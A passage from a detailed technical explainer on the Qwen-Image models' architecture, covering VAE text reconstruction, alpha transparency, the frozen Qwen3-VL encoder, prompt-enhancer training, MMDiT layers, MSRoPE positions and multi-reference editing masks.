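| RAE with DINOv2 | f16c768 | 19.24 | 14.32 | 0.039 | 6.64 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f32c192 | 31.13 | 23.84 | 0.856 | 18.33 |

It's unclear whether text is rebuilt better or worse than before, because the two comparisons differ in both the VAE and the test pictures, and either could explain the reversal. The suite's f16c64 model may have been trained more on text than the variant in 2.0. The old VAE also seems to do unusually well on the in-house collection, perhaps because the pictures resemble the documents on which Qwen retrained its decoder. It leads the VAE of FLUX.1-dev, from the German company Black Forest Labs, by 4 dB on that collection but trails FLUX.1-dev's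 by 1.3 dB on OmniDoc-TokenBench. The 3.8 dB drop is real for the in-house collection, but it's weak evidence that 2.0 handles lettering worse than its predecessor did.

A score of 0.924 still means that roughly one character in thirteen changes when the VAE only compresses and rebuilds a page. The transformer cannot correct this because its output passes through the same decoder. However, the test uses tiny letters. A headline on a 2048-pixel poster may be 150 pixels high and cover dozens of grid positions, so the limit matters mainly for footnotes, labels and dense slides.

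The easiest way to raise the limit is to store more numbers. The suite's f16c128 model stores twice as many at each position as f16c64, about 2.1 million in total for a 2048×2048 picture, and scores 0.962, higher than every f8 VAE in the comparison. The f32c192 model stores only three quarters as many numbers as f16c64, spread over 4,096 positions for a picture of that size. It scores 0.856, while rival f32 models score between 0.07 and 0.57.

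### Latents that are easier to learn

A VAE needs good diffusability as well as accurate reconstruction, as the last column of the table shows. To measure diffusability, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion transformer, SiT-XL, on the latents of each VAE. Every run used ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, the same published settings and 80 passes over the data. They left out guidance because the best amount varies with the size of the latent. They then scored the generated pictures with gFID, which measures how far their statistics are from those of real pictures.

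Replacing the first Qwen-Image's VAE with the new f16c64 VAE improved the transformer's gFID from 17.68 to 9.52. Both runs used 256 tokens of 64 numbers each, so the improvement came from latents that are easier to learn rather than from a longer sequence or larger tokens. This is the best-documented advantage of the new design, ahead of any saving in tokens.

The comparison with Step-Video suggests the same cause. Its VAE also uses the f16c64 setting, but its transformer ended up at 33.53, the worst f16 result in the test. The two VAEs differ in more than the alignment loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate that loss's effect, but it does show that a latent with 64 numbers per position can be good or bad.

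The team's claim that its models consistently beat other high-compression VAEs in this test is overstated. VA-VAE, the earlier work that introduced alignment with a vision network, reached 6.03 with half as many channels, though barely a third of the text survives its compression. RAE goes further and uses DINOv2 itself as the encoder. Its latents are easy to learn but almost useless for documents, with a text score of 0.039. Qwen's suite gives up some ease of learning to preserve text, which is surely the right compromise for a model that people use to make posters and slides.

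ImageNet labels such as "goldfish" are also much simpler than paragraph-length prompts. The team cites Qwen-Image-2.0 as proof that the latents work at full scale, and they evidently do. But nobody has trained an otherwise identical model on the old VAE, so it is unknown how much of 2.0's quality comes from the new VAE.

### What alpha stores

A pixel with an alpha of 0 is invisible, one with an alpha of 1 is solid, and values in between let part of the background through. A program that lays the picture over a background computes, for each colour:

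shown = α · colour + (1 − α) · background

A pixel on the soft edge of a leaf might have a green value of 120 and an alpha of 0.25. Its displayed green value is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 255 ≈ 221 over a white background (255) and 30 over a black one (0), so the same stored pixel looks right on both.

An ordinary picture of the leaf on white contains only the 221. That number could come from a faint dark edge or a solid pale one, which is why crude cut-outs carry a white fringe when a designer moves them to a dark page. The problem is worse for a photograph, where each pixel supplies three known numbers and there are seven to find: three for the subject's colour, three for the background's and one for alpha. A program can only estimate them using knowledge of how hair, fur and glass usually look. An image model has plenty of that knowledge, so it makes sense to have it produce alpha directly.

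The obstacle is the VAE. One that has only ever handled three colours has nowhere to put a fourth value.

### From layered pictures to transparent ones

Qwen's researchers faced this problem before 2.1, in the model that splits a finished picture into transparent layers. In *Qwen-Image-Layered*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute editing models' difficulty in preserving unedited areas to the fact that an ordinary picture has a single canvas, whereas professional design programs keep each element on its own layer. Each layer the model produces holds a meaningful part of the scene, and the number of layers can vary. A user can move, recolour or delete one layer without changing the others. Software then rebuilds the whole picture by applying the alpha formula from the bottom layer upwards.

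The input to this process has three channels and the output has four, and one transformer has to handle both. If ordinary and transparent pictures had unrelated latents, the transformer would have to learn two codes and translate between them. *Qwen-Image-Layered* therefore uses an RGBA-VAE, the first of its method's three components, to give both kinds of picture a shared latent representation. An ordinary picture can be treated as an RGBA picture with an alpha of 1 everywhere.

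TechNode reports that 2.1 "natively supports" both making and editing transparent pictures, which suggests that the model itself outputs alpha, without a separate program to remove the background afterwards. Qwen could have widened the VAE to four channels, as in the layered model. Or the system could compress alpha as a second, greyscale picture with an unchanged VAE, which would double the number of image tokens. The first seems more likely because it avoids the extra tokens, and because Yin and Zhang, the first two names on the layered paper, also contributed to the new VAE suite.

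If 2.1 does have a four-channel VAE, its other transparency features need no extra components. The prompt alone could determine whether a picture is opaque or partly transparent. Given "a kettle on a table", the transformer would produce a latent that decodes to an alpha of 1 everywhere, while "a kettle on a transparent background" would give an alpha of 0 around the kettle. In editing, the source picture's latent would bring its transparency into the sequence along with its colours, so the model could turn a logo blue without changing its soft edges. Cutting a person out of a photograph would be another edit, one that keeps the person's colours and sets the alpha of everything else to 0.

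With an alpha channel, a 2048×2048 image has 16.8 million values instead of 12.6 million, so at f16c64 each number in the latent would have to represent 16 values instead of 12. The added burden is smaller in practice because alpha is 0 or 1 over most of a typical image, and such flat areas compress to almost nothing. Hair, smoke and glass are harder to compress.

The training loss would also need to account for transparency. A plain L1 loss would penalise the VAE for colour errors even where alpha is 0 and the colour is invisible, which would waste capacity. One way to avoid this is to lay the original and the rebuilt picture over the same set of backgrounds and compare the results, so that only visible errors count.

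## How the prompt is read and expanded

A prompt reaches the diffusion transformer only through the condition encoder, which is Qwen2.5-VL in the first generation and Qwen3-VL in 2.0 and 2.1. In 2.0, a prompt enhancer can rewrite the user's prompt before the encoder processes it.

### How the encoder turns words into vectors

The image system takes vectors from inside a vision-language model before the model writes any words. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* prints the chat template that the first Qwen-Image uses for this step. The template contains a system prompt with a fixed instruction to describe the image, the user's text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The encoder never writes the description, but the instruction presumably shifts the vectors towards details such as colour and texture. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 probably use a similar template, since their encoder, Qwen3-VL,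 is also a chat model.

The opening of the template takes up about 34 tokens. According to *pipelines.architectures.qwen image*, Modular's documentation for its own version of the first model, developers should drop those tokens from the encoder's output. Nothing is lost, because attention in a chat model lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. The opening therefore gets the same vectors whatever the user types, and the user's tokens, which come later, have already drawn on the instruction.

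Backward-only attention also affects how the prompt is encoded. In "a red kettle", the vector for "kettle" can reflect the colour, but the vector for "red" is the same whether "kettle" or "wine" follows. This matters little in practice, because attention in a standard MMDiT works in both directions and can connect the two words later.

Older image models used simpler encoders. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the text half of CLIP, which cuts off a prompt after 77 tokens. Several later models added T5, a language model trained only on text. T5's vector for "enamel" reflects how writers use the word, so the diffusion transformer has to learn what enamel looks like from its own training pictures. A vision-language model has learned from both pictures and text, so its vector for "enamel" should better reflect what a shiny painted surface looks like.

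fal's *How to Use Qwen Image 2*, a guide from a company that hosts image models, describes 2.0 as a design that "pushes most of the intelligence into the encoder", unlike FLUX. The parameter counts fit this description, since the encoder is slightly larger than the transformer. But the contrast holds only for FLUX.1, as FLUX.2 also has a large vision-language model as its encoder.

### What freezing the encoder saves and costs

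Freezing the encoder, as the Qwen team did in both the first model and 2.0, saves memory. Adam, the training algorithm used for 2.0, stores two running averages for every parameter it adjusts, along with the parameter and its latest correction. In a common set-up this takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter encoder. A frozen encoder of that size needs about 16 gigabytes. Freezing also preserves what the encoder has already learned, which further training on image captions alone could erode.

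The drawback is that the diffusion transformer has to work with vectors that weren't designed for image generation. A token often covers several letters, so "TEA" may be encoded as a single vector with no explicit list of its letters. The transformer must learn which shapes go with that vector, and training can't adjust the encoder to make the spelling clearer. The transformer also can't recover any detail of the prompt that the encoder loses.

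Developers can reduce this problem while keeping the encoder frozen by using vectors from several of its layers. The first Qwen-Image uses only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word, and earlier layers may preserve details that the last one discards. Krea 2, another image model with a Qwen3-VL encoder, takes vectors from twelve layers and merges them inside its transformer, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. In describing the encoder in 2.0, the Qwen team doesn't specify which layers the model uses.

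### How a source picture enters

Changing a person's hair colour in an image should leave every detail of the face the same, whereas changing the person's pose should alter most of the pixels but keep the person recognisable. The Qwen team built the first Qwen-Image to handle both kinds of edit with dual encoding, in which the transformer receives both Qwen2.5-VL's vectors for the picture's meaning and the VAE's latent for its appearance.

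Qwen-Image-2.0 still runs the source picture through Qwen3-VL but keeps only the text vectors and uses the latent to represent the picture. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* introduces the change without giving a reason or comparing it with dual encoding.

One likely reason is speed. Qwen2.5-VL divides a picture into patches of 14×14 pixels and merges every four into one vector, so a 1024×1024 source picture yields about 1,300 vectors. In the first model's format, the source latent and the new picture take 4,096 tokens each. Leaving out the 1,300 vectors would shorten the sequence, not counting the text, from about 9,500 tokens to 8,200 and cut the number of attention comparisons by about a quarter.

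Some of what Qwen3-VL extracted from the picture remains after the picture vectors are discarded. If the picture comes before the instruction, as is usual with these models, the encoder can use it in every layer when computing the vector for each word of the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "make the older man's jacket green" and the photograph shows two men, with the older one on the left. The encoder has processed both faces by the time it reaches "jacket", so the vector for that word can include the older man's position. The transformer can then use this vector to find the right part of the latent.

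The text vectors keep only some of the information from a picture, mostly what the instruction refers to, and a short instruction such as "restore this photo" has few tokens in which to store it. Order also matters because the 2.0 design accepts alternating pictures and text, and a picture can't influence the vectors of a sentence that comes before it.

For everything else, the transformer must infer what the picture shows from the latent alone. The VAE in 2.0 should make this easier, since its training pushed the latents towards DINOv2's features. The latent may therefore now carry some of the meaning that Qwen2.5-VL's picture vectors supplied in the first model. Qwen has documented the new arrangement for 2.0, and 2.1 probably works in much the same way, since it uses the same encoder family and also edits pictures.

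### Turning a casual prompt into a detailed one

Image models learn from captions that are far more detailed than most requests. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the Qwen team wrote captions for slides, posters and comics that record the text and layout, and captions for flowcharts that list each element and its relations. A user who types "poster for a jazz night" specifies almost none of this. The transformer, which isn't a language model, then has to determine the layout, typeface and wording while it removes noise.

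The prompt enhancer fills in these details first. The team trained it on many pairs of short and detailed prompts, making each short prompt by removing information from a detailed description of a picture.

A language model classifies each description as general, portrait, text or complex text. The category determines which operations make sense, and the software then applies a random selection of these, using preset probabilities. The operations include removing mentions of the lighting or background, describing the layout or texture more vaguely, simplifying the style and switching to casual language. The table shows them applied to an invented description of the red kettle.

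| Operation | Prompt afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | A glossy red enamel kettle stands left of centre on a white wooden table, with the word TEA in cream capitals on its side. Soft light falls from a window on the left. The wall behind is pale green. |
| Remove lighting | A glossy red enamel kettle stands left of centre on a white wooden table, with the word TEA in cream capitals on its side. The wall behind is pale green. |
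| Remove background | A glossy red enamel kettle stands left of centre on a white wooden table, with the word TEA in cream capitals on its side. |
| Make layout and texture vague | A red kettle stands on a white table, with the word TEA in cream capitals on its side. |
| Use casual language | red kettle on a white table, says TEA |

Because the software records each operation, it can list them in reverse. For the kettle, the reversed list is to write the request out in full, decide how the lettering looks, choose materials and a position, add a wall, and add light. The team calls this list a chain of thought. In each training example, the enhancer learns to produce the chain and the original description from the short prompt. Different random choices of operations produce different short prompts, so one description can yield many examples, some with much vaguer prompts than others.

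Because each target description is of an existing picture, its details fit together. A language model inventing the details might put an object's shadow on the same side as the window that lights it. But many different descriptions can be shortened to the same prompt. A description of a dented kettle by firelight could also become "red kettle on a white table, says TEA". The enhancer can only learn which details are typical, so it may steer vague requests towards similar pictures.

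For editing, the team left out the random deletions and had a multimodal model condense long annotations into brief instructions. The source picture already sets the lighting and background, so an enhancer that added new ones to "make the jacket green" would spoil the edit.

The first phase of training only teaches the enhancer to imitate descriptions. An accurate description can still be a poor prompt, so the team added reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. The enhancer writes several versions of a prompt, a frozen image generator makes a picture from each, and a multimodal model scores the pictures for visual consistency and aesthetic quality. Fixed rules also check the text. Training then reinforces the kinds of rewriting that led to higher scores.

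Since the generator stays frozen, any improvement in the scores must come from the wording of the prompt. But training also fits the enhancer to that particular generator and to whatever the scoring model rates highly. An enhancer tuned on 2.0 might work less well with 2.1, and one trained for high aesthetic scores might make plain requests more decorative than the user wanted.

The team also uses the enhancer to fix failures. The team's automated system sorts bad results by cause, and when 2.0 can do the task but the prompt was unclear, the system changes the prompt instead of retraining the generator.

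The Qwen team says the enhancer "consistently improves generation quality, prompt following, and reasoning performance". They support this with a figure of a few selected examples, which can't show how often rewriting improves a picture or makes it worse. The examples do show where rewriting should help most. One prompt asks for an ink painting with the complete text of *Yellow Crane Tower*, a famous Chinese poem, but doesn't include the poem. A language model can recall the lines and add them to the prompt, so the generator only has to draw them. Another prompt asks for a 4×4 sudoku with three empty cells. The enhancer can work out a valid grid and specify it row by row. Without it, the diffusion transformer would have to work out the grid while drawing it.

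### Prompts of up to 1,000 tokens

Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, or very roughly 750 English words. This limit more likely comes from the transformer's training than from the encoder, whose native capacity is 256,000 tokens according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen3-VL*. The team removed pictures whose captions fell outside a set range of lengths, and a transformer can't be expected to handle prompts much longer than those it trained on.

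Computation isn't a strong reason for the limit either. If each position in the latent grid becomes one token, a 2048×2048 image takes 16,384 tokens. Adding 1,000 prompt tokens would increase the number of comparisons in attention by about 13%.

The allowance has to cover both the words that should appear in the picture and the description of everything else. A slide with 300 words of text uses about 400 tokens for those words, which leaves 600 for the layout, colours and illustrations. The enhancer's additions have to fit within the same allowance.

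Even when the text fits into the prompt, the model may draw it incorrectly. The Qwen team lists distorted characters, missing characters and collapsing layouts as common failures of image models as the text gets longer. Part of the reason is that a longer text gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model drew 99.9% of characters correctly and its errors were independent, a slide with 1,000 characters would be flawless only 37% of the time, and almost never if the model drew 99% correctly.

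### Whether 2.1 comes with an enhancer

For the first generation, Qwen left prompt rewriting to its online models. It warned users of Qwen-Image-Edit that results "may become unstable" without rewriting and strongly recommended its own tools. These tools send prompts for new pictures to Qwen-Plus, and prompts for edits, together with the source picture, to Qwen-VL-Max. The published examples require a key for Alibaba's online service. The sample code for new pictures also adds "Ultra HD, 4K, cinematic composition." to the end of every English prompt. By contrast, Tencent's *HunyuanImage-2.1* repository includes a downloadable model for rewriting prompts.

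The downloadable version of Qwen-Image-2.1 most likely has no prompt enhancer. Unsloth doesn't list one among the parts a user needs, and its quick-start instructions cover editing, transparency and memory but not prompt rewriting. The quick-start instructions on Qwen's page for Turbo don't cover it either. This evidence is indirect, and Qwen could still offer a separate rewriting tool or run one behind its paid API.

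Anyone who runs 2.1 at home should therefore expect to write detailed prompts or have a chat model expand short ones. Qwen3-VL could expand them, since the full model can write text as well as encode it, but it hasn't had the enhancer's special training.

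## The transformer that turns noise into an image

The diffusion transformer is the first part of the model to process the prompt's vectors and the noisy latent together. Before the first layer, one matrix converts each image token into a longer vector, and another converts the encoder's text vectors to the same length. According to Quadric, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers in 2.1, and the transformer has 32 layers.

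A 2048×2048 picture has a 128×128 latent, and each position in the latent becomes one token. These 16,384 image tokens and a 20-token prompt form a sequence of 16,404 vectors. Every layer outputs a sequence of the same shape as its input. After the last layer, a matrix turns each image token into predictions for its part of the latent.

### One layer, step by step

A layer changes each token's vector x twice, first with attention and then with a feed-forward network (FF):

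a = x + g₁ · Attention(α₁ · LN(x))

y = a + g₂ · FF(α₂ · LN(a))

LN stands for normalisation. The values of α and g depend on t, the amount of noise left in the picture. The result, y, goes into the next layer. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes the normalisation, the α values and the type of feed-forward network for 2.0. The g values, which set how strongly each change counts, come from the standard MMDiT design, and 2.0 may not have kept them.

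Both lines add a correction to the vector instead of replacing it. A patch of the kettle can therefore keep the colour an early layer gave it while a later layer changes its texture.

**Normalisation.** LayerNorm takes a copy of x, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation. A toy vector of (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and so does (200, 400, 600, 800). The matrices that follow therefore always receive numbers of about the same size, however large the numbers in x have grown.

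**Modulation.** The normalised vector enters, and a version of it adjusted to t leaves. Suppose the last number in the toy vector responds to fine texture. At t = 0.9, when noise still hides the texture, α might be 0.1 and shrink the 1.34 to 0.13. At t = 0.1 it might be 1.5 and raise it to 2.01. The conventional form of modulation also adds an offset, which Qwen-Image-2.0 leaves out:

conventional: h' = αh + β

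2.0: h' = αh

The offset β is the same for every token, so it shifts a patch of wall and a patch of kettle by the same amount. Without β, a number that is 0 after normalisation stays at 0.

The Qwen team calls α and β "scalar modulation parameters". Taken literally, that would mean one α for the whole vector, whereas standard models have one for each number in it. Qwen-Image-2.1 has too few parameters for a large modulation matrix in every layer. Literal scalars would explain this, because a matrix that produces one number from 4,096 has only 4,096 parameters. But "scalar" may just be loose wording, and one matrix shared by all layers would explain the count equally well.

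The attention layer compares the queries and keys of the modulated vectors in parallel heads. One head can connect a kettle patch to the word "red" while another connects it to the surrounding patches. If 2.1 kept the first model's head size of 128 numbers, it has 4,096 / 128 = 32 heads.

In the standard design, the word vectors also take in information from the image patches, so the vector for "red" changes as the image forms. The layer computes one correction per token and adds it to x.

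Before the comparison, the layer passes every query and key through RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean:

RMSNorm(q) = q / √(mean of the squares of q)

Normalization turns a two-number query of either (3, 4) or (300, 400) into (0.85, 1.13). Trained factors then scale each number. Without these factors, a query or key of 128 numbers would always have a length of √128, or about 11.3, and the score q·k / √d could never exceed 11.3, however large the numbers in the token became.

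**The feed-forward network.** Attention moves information between tokens, while this last step works on each token separately. A normalised and modulated copy of a enters, and a correction of the same length leaves. In 2.0 the network is a SwiGLU:

h = Φ₁(x) ⊗ σ(Φ₂(x)), where σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The network's input is x. The matrices Φ₁ and Φ₂ each lengthen it, probably to 12,288 numbers in 2.1, and ⊗ multiplies the two results number by number. A third matrix shortens the product to the original length. The function σ, called SiLU, is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones, so the output of Φ₂ controls how much of the output of Φ₁ is kept.

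Suppose that at one of the inner positions Φ₁ gives 3 for both a kettle patch and the word "kettle", but Φ₂ gives 2 for the patch and −4 for the word. The result is 3 × 1.76 = 5.28 for the patch and 3 × (−0.072) ≈ −0.22 for the word. The signal gets through for the patch but almost vanishes for the word, which matters because the model processes both with the same weights.

### How MSRoPE gives each token a position

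Without position information, a kettle above a table would be no different to the network from a kettle below it.

MSRoPE rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. As a simple example, a pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface and turned by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) for every step of position. Two arrows of length 1 that start out identical have a dot product of 1 at the same position, 0.88 one step apart and 0.07 three steps apart. The result depends only on how far apart the positions are, so positions 1 and 4 give the same dot product as positions 101 and 104.

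Each head in the first Qwen-Image has 64 such pairs, including 28 for the row and 28 for the column. Each pair rotates at its own speed, so the head can use fast pairs to tell neighbouring positions apart and slow pairs to capture long distances.

For a picture of 4×4 patches and a prompt of three tokens, "red", "kettle" and "TEA", MSRoPE counts rows and columns from the centre of the picture. It places the three tokens along the picture's diagonal, extended beyond the bottom right corner.

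| Row / column | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | patch | patch | patch | patch | | | |
| −1 | patch | patch | patch | patch | | | |
| 0 | patch | patch | patch | patch | | | |
| 1 | patch | patch | patch | patch | | | |
| 2 | | | | | red | | |
| 3 | | | | | | kettle | |
| 4 | | | | | | | TEA |

The patch in the bottom left corner is at row 1, column −2, and "red" is at row 2, column 2, so they are 1 row and 4 columns apart. At 0.5 radians per step, a row pair contributes 0.88 to their score and a column pair contributes −0.42. The network has to learn to compensate for this distance, which is meaningless because "red" is no more related to the bottom right of the picture than to the top left. Any scheme that places text on the image grid has this drawback.

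The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* compares MSRoPE with two alternatives. The traditional MMDiT scheme puts the text after a flattened list of patches. In the example, the patches would be numbered 0 to 15 and the words 16 to 18. A patch and the one below it would be 4 apart in this picture but 8 apart in one twice as wide, so the network would have to relearn what "below" means for each width.

Seedream 3.0 places text in a single row, so "red", "kettle" and "TEA" would be at columns 2, 3 and 4 of row 0, where a wider picture would have patches. All three words have the same row number, so the 28 row pairs carry no information about word order. MSRoPE places text along a diagonal, where a word two places later is two rows and two columns away. Both the row and column pairs therefore encode word order, much as in an ordinary language model.

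Placing text on the diagonal reduces its overlap with patches but doesn't remove it. No word shares a position with a patch of the same picture, but a position that holds a word in one picture can hold a patch in a larger one. For example, "red" was at row 2, column 2 in the small picture. An 8×8 picture has a patch there, and its text starts at row 4.

Counting from the centre helps when training moves to larger pictures. The team started training 2.0 at 256×256 pixels and went up to 2048×2048. With one token per 16×16 pixels, the rows are numbered −8 to 7 at the smallest size and −64 to 63 at the largest. If they were counted from a corner, the numbers would run up to 127, twice as far beyond the range used at the start of training, and the middle of the picture would move from row 8 to row 64 instead of staying at row 0.

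These reasons are sensible, but the team illustrates them with a diagram and gives no scores for the other schemes, so it is unknown how much MSRoPE improves the pictures.

### One set of weights or two

The dual-stream layers of the first Qwen-Image have separate matrices for patches and words. In a single-stream layer, every token passes through the same matrices.

A model called an MMDiT can be dual-stream or single-stream. The Qwen team describes the first Qwen-Image as a "standard double-stream MMDiT". It also calls the transformer in 2.0 an MMDiT, although that model's text and image tokens form a "unified stream" in a "shared transformer backbone". Hugging Face likewise describes Krea 2 as a "single-stream MMDiT". The term began with dual-stream models and now seems to cover any diffusion transformer in which text and image tokens attend to each other. The parameter count of 2.1 suggests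 that it has single-stream layers too.

Sharing weights between text and image patches saves memory much more than time, since each patch passes through only one set of matrices either way. In the first Qwen-Image, the attention and feed-forward weights used only for text take up about 13.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, even though they may process only 20 tokens.

The drawback of sharing is that each matrix has to handle two very different kinds of data. Words come in as the finished output of a language model, and patches as noise with a little picture in it. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room to keep some directions for words and others for patches, and SwiGLU can open a position for only one kind, as in the kettle example. But any position the network reserves for words is unavailable for patches, so the shared layer has less capacity for each kind than two separate layers of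 the same width.

When text and image patches would benefit from different weights, training is also likely to adjust a shared matrix mostly to suit the patches. A 20-token prompt makes up about 0.1% of the sequence for a 2048×2048 picture, and even a 1,000-token prompt makes up under 6%. Training measures the error only on the image tokens. A dual-stream layer has separate text weights, which change only in response to text. If sharing weights does harm, it should appear first in long prompts with many separate requirements.

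Other models show that any harm from sharing weights between words and image patches is tolerable. Z-Image, from another team at Alibaba, is a single-stream diffusion transformer with 6 billion parameters. According to the model card *Z-Image-Turbo*, its fast version matches or exceeds leading competitors in 8 passes through the network. Black Forest Labs has gradually moved towards single-stream layers too. FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream layers followed by 38 single-stream ones, and FLUX.2-dev has 8 followed by 48. Both models use separate weights for words and patches in the early layers, where they differ most, and shared weights afterwards.

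None of this isolates the effect of sharing, because these models also differ in their training pictures, captions and encoders. A fair test would keep those the same, but its result would depend on how the two models' sizes were matched. With the same number of parameters, a single-stream model can have about twice as many layers, so it does about twice as much work on each patch and should have a clear advantage. With the same number of layers and the same width, a dual-stream model has twice the parameters at nearly the same speed and would probably do better. The first comparison is more relevant for a model that people run on their own graphics cards, where memory is usually a tighter limit than speed, so the choice of a single stream looks right.

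### When the numbers inside the network grow too large

The Qwen team observed that training on text and images together can make the activations, the numbers that pass through the network, excessively large. This leads to what the 2.0 report calls premature neuron saturation. The report cites Sun and colleagues (2024), who described language models in which a few activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest.

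x can grow like this because each layer adds two corrections to it and normalises only the copies that enter attention and the feed-forward network, so nothing shrinks x itself. If every correction in a 32-layer model added 10 to the same number in x, the 64 corrections would raise that number by 640.

One very large number in a vector can make LayerNorm shrink the differences between the others. If the toy vector were (2, 4, 6, 800) instead of (2, 4, 6, 8), LayerNorm would turn its first three numbers into −0.583, −0.577 and −0.572. The gap between the first two would shrink from 0.89 to about 0.006, which would barely affect the output of the matrices that follow. A vector of 4,096 numbers needs a much larger outlier for the same effect.

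Rounding makes the problem worse. The sample code on Qwen's page for the Turbo version of 2.1 loads the model in bfloat16, a compact number format with only two to three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only every fourth whole number, so a small correction can be lost. For example, adding 1 to 800 gives 800.

A neuron saturates when its output stops responding to its input. GELU, the function in the feed-forward network of a standard MMDiT, gives practically 0 for inputs of both −10 and −9. Training adjusts a weight according to how a slight change in it would alter the error. If the neuron's output doesn't change, the error doesn't either, and the weight stops improving. Attention can saturate too. With scores of 20 and 0, the first token gets more than 99.9999% of the attention, and a small change in either score has almost no effect.

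RMSNorm on the queries and keys deals with the problem in attention by capping the scores. The report lists it with the other two features as a way to stabilise training, but the first Qwen-Image already had it. That model used LayerNorm everywhere else, and 2.0 does the same.

Dropping β from the modulation plausibly helps too, though the team doesn't explain how. An offset like β lets the network directly raise one number in every token at once. Without it, the modulated value is only a multiple of a normalised one, which is rarely far from 0. The network can still produce a large value through a large α, so dropping β removes only one way the problem can arise.

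The report's case for SwiGLU as the remedy for large activations is harder to follow. SiLU does flatten out more slowly than GELU. At −4 its output is −0.07, against about −0.0001 for GELU, so a neuron at that point can still learn. But the multiplication in SwiGLU can also make large values larger. Doubling Φ₁ and Φ₂ in the kettle example from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 would raise the result from 5.28 to about 23.6, or 4.5 times as much. GELU's output would only about double if its input went from 2 to 4. SwiGLU is common in language models mainly because it gives better results for the same number of parameters, which may be the stronger reason for using it here.

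An ablation, an experiment that removes one feature and keeps everything else the same, could settle these questions. The report's chapter on architecture contains no ablations of the modulation, SwiGLU or RMSNorm, and no measurements of the activations before and after the changes. The model trained successfully with all three features, but it is unclear how much each contributes and whether 2.0 would have failed without any one of them.

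### Which of these features carried over to 2.1

Qwen's page for Turbo lists a separate Diffusers pipeline class for the model, QwenImage21Pipeline, which is the code that runs the encoder, transformer and VAE in order. A new class is consistent with a different encoder and support for transparency, but it doesn't show what happens inside a layer. The evidence for 2.1 is therefore indirect for most of the features below. A dash marks a size that the architecture chapter of the 2.0 report doesn't give.

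| Feature | First Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for text and images | Separate | Shared | Mostly or wholly shared, judging by its size |
| Layers | 60 | – | 32 (Quadric) |
| Width | 3,072 | – | 4,096 (Quadric) |
| Heads | 24 of 128 numbers | – | 32, if the head size is unchanged |
| Inner width of the feed-forward network | 12,288 | – | 12,288, if it is a SwiGLU |
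| Feed-forward network | Two matrices | SwiGLU, three matrices | Probably SwiGLU |
| Modulation | αh + β | αh | Depends on t in every layer (Quadric), form unknown |
| Queries and keys | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | Probably RMSNorm |
| Positions | MSRoPE | MSRoPE | Probably MSRoPE |

RMSNorm and MSRoPE are the safest guesses for what Qwen-Image-2.1 uses, since both were kept in the much larger redesign between the first model and 2.0. The parameter count provides some separate evidence for SwiGLU.

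That count is based on every head having its own keys and values. Krea 2 instead uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set, so the key and value matrices are smaller. If 2.1 did the same with four heads per set, attention would need about 0.8 billion fewer parameters in total. The feed-forward network could then be wider than 12,288, or each layer could have its own modulation matrix after all.

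## Editing with up to ten reference images

Each reference image lengthens the transformer's input. The model uses one token for each 16×16 block of pixels, so a 2048×2048 output image takes 16,384 tokens and a 1024×1024 reference takes 4,096. Ten references of that size add 40,960 tokens, two and a half times as many as the output image.

An ordinary diffusion model processes the whole sequence again at every denoising step, and most of that work is repetition. Over 40 steps, the new picture, or target, turns from noise into a finished image, but a reference image, such as a photograph of a sofa, stays the same.

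Qwen's demonstrations of 2.1 include a picture made from six portraits, a room with ten furnishings, and a virtual try-on that uses five inputs to dress a person in clothes from other images. Martindale shows a living room that the model generated from several references. A year earlier, Qwen recommended only one to three input images for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509.

### Telling ten pictures apart

A request such as "put the coat from the second picture on the man in the first" works only if the model can match "second picture" to the right tokens. The condition encoder does part of this matching. The published code for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 labels the inputs "Picture 1", "Picture 2" and so on before the encoder processes them. Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts interleaved text and pictures, so a phrase can also appear right next to the picture it refers to.

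The transformer needs its own way to keep the pictures apart, because each has a patch at row 0, column 0. In the first generation, MSRoPE gives each picture a different frame number. A target patch and the source patch at the same place then differ only in frame number, so the 112 of the 128 numbers in a query or key that encode row and column get the same rotation for both patches. This makes copying easy to learn, since attention can match the two patches by position alone. Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps MSRoPE, and 2.1 probably does too.

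Adding references also divides attention among more images. Suppose each portrait is a single token, and a patch of one face in a group picture has an attention score of 4 with the right portrait and 2 with every other portrait. The right portrait gets a weight of 0.88 with one other portrait, 0.60 with five others, and 0.45 with nine others. Restoring the weight to 0.88 with nine others would require a score gap of about 4.2 instead of 2. A model that handles two references well may therefore blend faces or mix up patterns when it has ten.

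### Masking text by the token and images by the chunk

Qwen-Image-2.1 avoids most of the repeated work with mixed-granularity attention, which is named for its attention mask. The mask determines which tokens each token can use. It sets the scores for all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights 0.

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Qwen-Image-2.1 applies this mask to text token by token, but treats each image as a single chunk. A patch can draw on every other patch in its image and on anything earlier in the sequence, but not on anything after the image.

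The two units suit the two kinds of data. Words have an order, and the encoder has already processed them in that order, but image patches have no order. If the model masked an image patch by patch, the top left corner would get no information about the rest of the picture.

The table shows the mask for the coat request, with the man in reference 1 and the coat in reference 2. Each row lists what one group of tokens can attend to.

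| Tokens | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Instruction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | All patches | – | – | – |
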